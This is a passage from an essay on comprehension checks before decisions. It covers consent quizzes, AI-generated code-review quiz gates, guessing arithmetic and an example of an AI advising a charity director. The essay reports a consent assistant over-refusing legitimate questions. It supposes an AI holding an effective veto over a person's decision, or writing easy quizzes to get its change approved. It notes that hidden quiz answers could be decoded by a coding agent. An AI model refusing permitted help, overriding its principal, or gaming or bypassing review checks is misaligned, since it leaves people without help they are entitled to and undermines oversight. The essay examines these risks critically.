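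A consent assistant also has to decline some questions. *RESPECT* (Giorgi, Ryan and Kim, 2026) presents one that answers from a study's approved documents and is meant to refuse questions where an answer could sway the decision, such as whether to take part. The assistant refused 97 of 100 questions it should not have answered, while GPT-4, working from the same consent form, refused 90. But it answered only 69 per cent of the legitimate questions, and GPT-4 answered all of them. Five members of the research team rated its answers highly, but no prospective participant has used it yet. The charity's AI will face the same trade-off when the director asks which grant it would choose. If it refuses too readily, it may leave her without facts she needs.

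### When people have to pass

A comprehension check tests whether a person understands a decision before anyone acts on it. One of the clearest counts of how many people fail such a check comes from outside medicine. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents read the app's privacy policy in one of six formats, then took a six-question quiz from memory. They needed five right answers to pass.

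In three of the formats, parents had to pass the quiz before they could consent. Of the 151 parents in these groups, 38 passed at the first attempt. The other 113 saw which questions they had got wrong, reviewed the material and took the quiz again. Only 29 of them passed, so 84 of the 151 parents, or 56 per cent, could not consent.

In the other formats, parents could consent whatever their score. About 97 per cent did, whether they had passed or failed, so consent without a check was almost no evidence of understanding.

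Patients would probably do better than these parents, who had little at stake. Half of the parents given a plain text policy spent ten seconds or less on it. The format of the second lesson may also matter. Among parents who retook the quiz, 34 per cent passed when the policy came in short pages with plain explanations beside the key terms, and 18 per cent passed when the same explanations came on one long page. But the groups were small, and 44 per cent of parents with the paged version found the process a burden, compared with 17 per cent of those with plain text.

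Luck affected the results too. In every group, parents who retook the quiz got at least a fifth of the questions wrong that they had answered correctly the first time. With only six questions, a few lucky or unlucky answers can decide who passes. The chance of getting at least five of six right is

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶,

where p is the chance of getting each question right. Someone who knows the material well enough to have p = 0.8 passes 66 per cent of the time, so about one in three such people would fail. With three attempts and no further teaching, 96 per cent of them would pass eventually. But so would 29 per cent of people with p = 0.5, up from 11 per cent with one attempt. Repeat attempts protect people who understand, but they also let through more people who don't.

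### Whose choice it is

A pass mark can take a decision away from the person it belongs to, and less educated people are more likely to fail. Among the parents in Ma's study, 12 per cent of those with a high-school education passed at the first attempt, compared with 32 per cent of those with a graduate degree. A medical trial with such a rule would turn away more of the less educated patients, who are already under-represented in trials. Many of those turned away would have all four of Appelbaum and Grisso's abilities and would have failed because the form was badly written.

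Some patients have no time to learn about a trial before deciding whether to join. *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* questions whether patients must understand the research in cases such as emergencies in childbirth. Other patients may not want to learn about it. Nishimura and colleagues point out that some people join a trial because they trust the doctor who recommended it, and that trust may matter more to them than the details.

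Defenders of testing can reply that a failed test should lead to more teaching, not to exclusion. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* supports this by describing the help patients already rely on to decide, from leaflets to talks with several clinicians. A language model could add explanations adjusted to each patient. Ma's results are somewhat encouraging, because parents without a bachelor's degree were more likely than graduates to pass on the second attempt, though the numbers were small. But about three in four of the parents who got a second lesson still failed. The reply is convincing only if the next lesson differs from the last and someone has decided what happens to people who never pass.

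More teaching costs the director little, since going over one idea again with seven new cases takes 14 minutes, or $28 of her time. The greater danger is that the AI would in effect have a veto over her decisions if it wrote the test, marked it and refused to act until she passed. The board should therefore set the pass mark and decide in advance what happens if she keeps failing. The AI might then have to tell her exactly what she has got wrong, suggest that she talk to a trustee, and carry out her choice if she still wants it.

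The test should also apply to both grants. In medicine, a patient who refuses an operation usually doesn't have to pass a test, because doing nothing is the default. The director has no such default, since people also die if she keeps the money. If she had to pass a test to fund the long shot but not the sure programme, the test would push her towards the sure programme.

### Whether people decide differently

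Better understanding has rarely changed what people decide. In the trials where Nishimura and colleagues could track enrolment, it stayed the same or rose when people were helped to understand, except in one trial of 57 cancer patients. Doctors in that trial followed a procedure for disclosing everything. Understanding scores rose from 62 to 74 per cent, and fewer patients enrolled. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* cites an older review in which people given more information and more time to reflect also tended to agree less often. Full disclosure may therefore put some people off, though most improvements to consent don't.

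About 29 per cent of people who read the longest of Emanuel's three consent forms said they would probably join the trial, compared with 19 per cent for each of the shorter forms. The cause of this difference is hard to identify. It could be chance, and even if the difference is real, better understanding doesn't explain it, because readers of the three-page form understood no more than readers of the long one.

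Satisfaction is also a poor guide to what patients have understood. Nishimura and colleagues had satisfaction data for 11 interventions. None lowered satisfaction, and several raised it. But patients in Aydin's study learned more and were no more satisfied. Gan's study found higher satisfaction, but it is not known whether those patients had learned more.

Most of these studies didn't measure whether the choice suited the person who made it. The AI could ask the director this a month after her decision, before either programme has reported results. The long shot will probably fail, and if the AI waited until then, her answer might reflect her disappointment more than the quality of her decision.

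## Quizzes that block a code change until its author understands it

Software developers can install a check much like the privacy-policy quiz that most parents failed. An AI reads a proposed change to a program and writes questions about it, and nobody can add the change until a person answers them correctly. This is meant to stop people from accepting code just because it works. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of people editing an existing program with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, describes a participant whose code passed all 13 automatic tests but who scored 5 out of 13 for comprehension.

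### Two quizzes written by AI

On GitHub, a website where teams store and edit code, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before anyone merges it into the program. *PR Quiz*, by dkamm, describes a tool of the same name that quizzes the reviewer when they approve a change. An OpenAI model writes the multiple-choice questions. By default, the tool ignores changes of fewer than 100 lines and gives the reviewer ten minutes and three attempts, though a team can allow unlimited attempts. In *Show HN*, where dkamm announced the tool, dkamm reported that reasoning models cost more but wrote better questions in limited testing.

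Commit Comprehension Gate tests the person who proposed the change. Its maker, IslandBytes, says in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* that Anthropic's Claude writes three multiple-choice questions about the changed lines and the tool posts them under the pull request. The author has to get all three right but can retry as often as they like. The questions stay the same until the author changes the code again. A typical quiz costs five to ten cents.

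### How developers use comprehension gates

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by working developers, about teams that no longer understand their own software. Many of the remedies in these articles need no special tool. One developer's rule is never to ship code they can't explain. Another wants at least one person to fully understand each AI-written change before it reaches users. A third expects the author to explain how the code could fail and why they chose that approach. One source describes an automated version, in which a coding agent quizzes the developer about a change and won't save it until they can explain it.

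Tavantzis and colleagues suggest using ordinary code review as the gate, with the reviewer asking about the author's reasoning and assumptions. When the author can't explain something, they recommend resolving that before merging rather than rejecting the change. They advise against scoring individuals, because developers may hide what they don't understand if their managers will see the results. They don't estimate how many teams use gates or test whether gates work, so their review is evidence only of what some developers recommend.

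### Whether a quiz improves the decision

No trial appears to have shown that a quiz makes people better at deciding whether to accept a change. The closest one measured whether participants could repair their code afterwards. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) gave 78 novice programmers up to 90 minutes to build a web app for choosing courses. One group worked without AI, another used Claude freely, and a third used Claude but had to explain each substantial piece of code Claude wrote in their own words before they could add it. GPT-4o scored the explanations from 1 to 5, and anyone who scored below 3 got guiding questions and tried again.

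Sankaranarayanan then took Claude away, put a bug in everyone's program and gave them 30 minutes to fix it. Of the 26 people who had been required to explain their code, 16 succeeded, compared with 6 of the 26 who had used Claude freely and 18 of the 26 who had worked without AI. Explaining took a median of 14 minutes, and the apps from that group worked about as well as those from the group that had used Claude freely.

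The gate might have helped less with a different bug. The standard question was how the code handled updates to the app's data, and the bug was in that part of the program. Sankaranarayanan's example of an explanation that barely passes describes the instruction that the bug removed, so the learners had in effect practised for the repair task. Even so, 10 of the 26 people who passed the gate by explaining their code couldn't fix the bug. The trial also didn't measure whether explaining code led anyone to reject bad code.

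Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) did measure whether people accepted flawed work, though their questions had no right answers. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and its draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step. A second group had to imagine that the most important step had failed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

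People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who imagined a failure, but not reliably less often than those who just clicked "Proceed". A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, suggested that looking for assumptions made their feedback less accurate than clicking "Proceed". Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment doesn't show that examining a plan helps. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, but it didn't reliably reduce their mistakes.

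Researchers could test quizzes by planting faults in some code changes and randomly assigning reviewers to take a quiz or not. They would count how many faulty changes each group approved and how many good ones it rejected. A quiz could help by making people study the change beforehand, or by making them go back and learn more if they fail. It would do neither if people who failed just guessed again.

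### What a pass is worth

A pass can still tell a team something about whether the author understands, and it is possible to estimate how much. Suppose half of authors understand their change and answer each question correctly with probability 0.9. The rest can narrow four options to two and then have to guess, so they are right half the time. With three questions, an author who understands passes with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and one who doesn't passes with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The share of first-time passers who understand is

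0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 0.125) = 0.85.

So an author who passes once has about an 85 per cent chance of understanding the change, up from 50 per cent before the quiz. If only one author in five understood to begin with, a pass would raise the chance from 20 to 59 per cent.

Now allow five attempts, with fresh questions each time, and assume that nobody learns anything in between. Almost everyone who understands passes eventually, but so do 49 per cent of those who don't:

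1 − (1 − 0.729)⁵ = 0.999 and 1 − (1 − 0.125)⁵ = 0.487.

A pass now raises the chance of understanding only to 0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.487), or about 67 per cent. That figure combines people who passed at once with people who kept guessing, and the number of attempts separates them well:

| Attempt on which the author first passed | Chance that the author understands |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 64% |
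| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 5% |

A tool that records only "passed" loses this information. Allowing unlimited attempts at the same three questions is worse, because an author who has narrowed each question to two options has only eight combinations to try. Everyone can then pass, so a pass is no evidence of understanding.

### Guessing and asking another AI

One remedy for guessing is to ask more questions at once. Five attempts at a three-question quiz use 15 questions. If authors instead answered all 15 in one sitting and needed 12 right, 94 per cent of those who understand the change would pass, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of those who don't. A pass would then raise the chance that an author understands it to 98 per cent.

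Another remedy is to remove the options and ask the author to type what the program would produce for a given input. If someone who doesn't understand the change has a one in ten chance of getting each answer right, passing three questions raises the chance that the author understands it to 99.9 per cent.

Neither remedy works if the author gets the answers from a chatbot. Commit Comprehension Gate accepts answers only from the author's account, but that doesn't show who worked them out. It also stores the answers in a hidden part of the comment, using a standard encoding that a coding agent could reverse in seconds. If people who don't understand their code can copy correct answers from an AI, they will pass as often as people who understand theirs.

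A time limit makes people prepare, but it won't stop them from using a chatbot, which can answer in seconds. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on understanding code with AI help, allowed two to three minutes for four questions so that participants had to read the code beforehand. It also removed the AI tool during the quiz.

For important work, a person could question the author directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that independent auditors check whether AI developers understand their own research, with no AI help during the review. The auditors could delay the work, and the developers could appeal. This would take far more staff time than an automated quiz, so it suits a few important changes better than every pull request.

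### Trivia and teaching to the test

A question about what a change will do is better than one about a function's name, which the author can answer by searching the text. In a sample quiz from another tool, sphinx-ci, a change reduces the default number of retries from three to zero, and the author has to say what happens to existing users. To answer, the author has to realise that one failed request may now cause an error where the program used to try again.

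The questions in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* tested four skills: modifying the code, summarising it, running it in one's head and describing its structure. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) reports that researchers have also asked people to find and fix faults in code. All these kinds of question are harder to answer by searching for a word.

Even good questions lose their value if people have already practised the answers, as Sankaranarayanan's learners may have done. To avoid this, an AI should set aside some cases before the lesson and use them only in the test. At least one should require the learner to apply an idea from the lesson in an unfamiliar form.

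Asking the author to explain a change in their own words, as in teach-back, makes memorised answers less useful, but the explanation can still say very little. Of the explanations that Sankaranarayanan's grader rejected, 62 per cent just repeated the request or the names in the code without explaining why the code worked. Some people check their understanding without any gate, such as a student in Ahmad (2026), *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, who describes rewriting AI-generated code and making sure they understood it before using it.

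Lumbroso suggests making explanations testable by having them state what would have led to a different choice. Suppose an agent has two versions of a file and keeps the newer one "because the older one still referenced the removed endpoint", a part of the program that no longer exists. A reader can predict that the agent might have kept the older version if that part were still there. Lumbroso designed this test for the records that AI agents keep, but a reviewer could also use it on a person's explanation.

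Planted errors test whether someone will object to a mistake. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment with students, mixed four sound AI suggestions with four flawed ones, so anyone who accepted or rejected them all would be right only half the time. A team could do the same in a practice copy of its program, as long as it warned people beforehand and showed them the errors afterwards. Without a warning, developers might stop trusting what the AI tells them.

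### When the teacher sets and marks the test

If one AI explains a change, writes the quiz and marks the answers, a single misunderstanding can affect all three. Suppose a change deletes temporary files and customer records, but the AI misses the customer records. It will teach that the change deletes only temporary files, and fail an author who answers correctly. An AI trying to get the change approved could also ask only easy questions.

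The remedy is an independent examiner that reads the code itself and never sees the lesson. Sankaranarayanan had an OpenAI model grade explanations of Claude's code because models may favour their own style of output. But a different model can still miss the same fault or be bad at grading. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) reports that a cheap AI judge gave plausible reasons for its scores but could barely tell good answers from bad ones. The developers discovered this only by checking its scores on answers whose quality they already knew. A team could test its examiner the same way, on explanations that experienced developers have already marked.

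### After a failed check

With the three-question quiz, about 24 per cent of authors who fail on their first attempt do understand the change (0.271 ÷ (0.271 + 0.875)). The AI should therefore ask authors who fail how they reached their answers before deciding that they need more teaching, because they may have misread a question or the question may have been bad. If experienced developers often get a question wrong too, the AI should replace it.

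If the author really has misunderstood, the AI should work out which idea is missing, teach it in a different way and test it with a new case. Guiding questions can help teach it. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, people most often passed on their second try, after one round of guiding questions. They might have learned what the code does, or just what the grader wanted to hear, and a new case would help to tell which. Repeating the old question would mostly test whether they remember the correction.

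Meanwhile, the change should stay out of the program. Sphinx-ci lets changes through if its service is down, which is reasonable when a change corrects a spelling mistake but dangerous when it deletes records. The AI could also split a large change into parts that one person can understand. One developer in Tavantzis's review never generates more code than they can review in one sitting.

People who keep failing quizzes on finished work may need to take part earlier, although this would take more of their time. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an AI agent that pauses after each important step so that the user can question or correct it. The researchers reported that users in a 16-person trial caught errors they would have missed by reviewing only the finished spreadsheet.

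If none of this works, the AI should pass the question to someone else with the authority to decide, and report what the author still gets wrong. Ahmad points out that the students who most need to check an AI's code are the least able to, so telling them to look more carefully is not enough.

### A check for the charity director

The charity director's check should have two parts, because only some of her answers can be right or wrong. The first part covers facts and predictions. To make guessing harder, the AI should ask her to work out numbers instead of choosing from a list. It could describe a new programme that can start only if a second donor joins, which has a 50 per cent chance. If the programme starts, it has a 4 per cent chance of saving 600 people. On average, it would save 0.5 × 0.04 × 600 = 12 lives, the same as the long shot. If she has only learned to multiply the last two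 numbers, she will answer 24.

The AI could also warn her that a summary of the third grant may contain a mistake, then show her one that gives the average number of lives saved as 36. The summary leaves out the 1 per cent chance that the grant causes 1,800 deaths, which lowers the average to 18. An AI from another company could write the questions from the grant documents without seeing the lesson. That AI should also check the odds against the original evidence.

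The second part is about how she weighs the odds, and nobody should grade it. Suppose she says she would fund the long shot if its chance of success were at least 5 per cent. The AI could offer her an imaginary version with a 6 per cent chance. If she refuses, she may have set the threshold without much thought, or have another reason she hasn't mentioned, such as having to explain a failure to her trustees. The AI should let her revise either answer.

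The AI could also ask her to identify the assumptions about her in its plan, as Ghosh and colleagues asked people to do with writing plans. She might notice that the AI has treated this as the only risky grant she will ever make, when she expects to make dozens. The AI would then have misunderstood her, and should correct its plan before asking her to choose.

If she fails the first part, the AI should hold the money while it teaches her the missing idea, unless people would die because of the delay. It shouldn't treat her failure as a choice of the sure programme. Once she passes, it should fund whichever grant she chooses, even if the AI would have weighed the odds differently.
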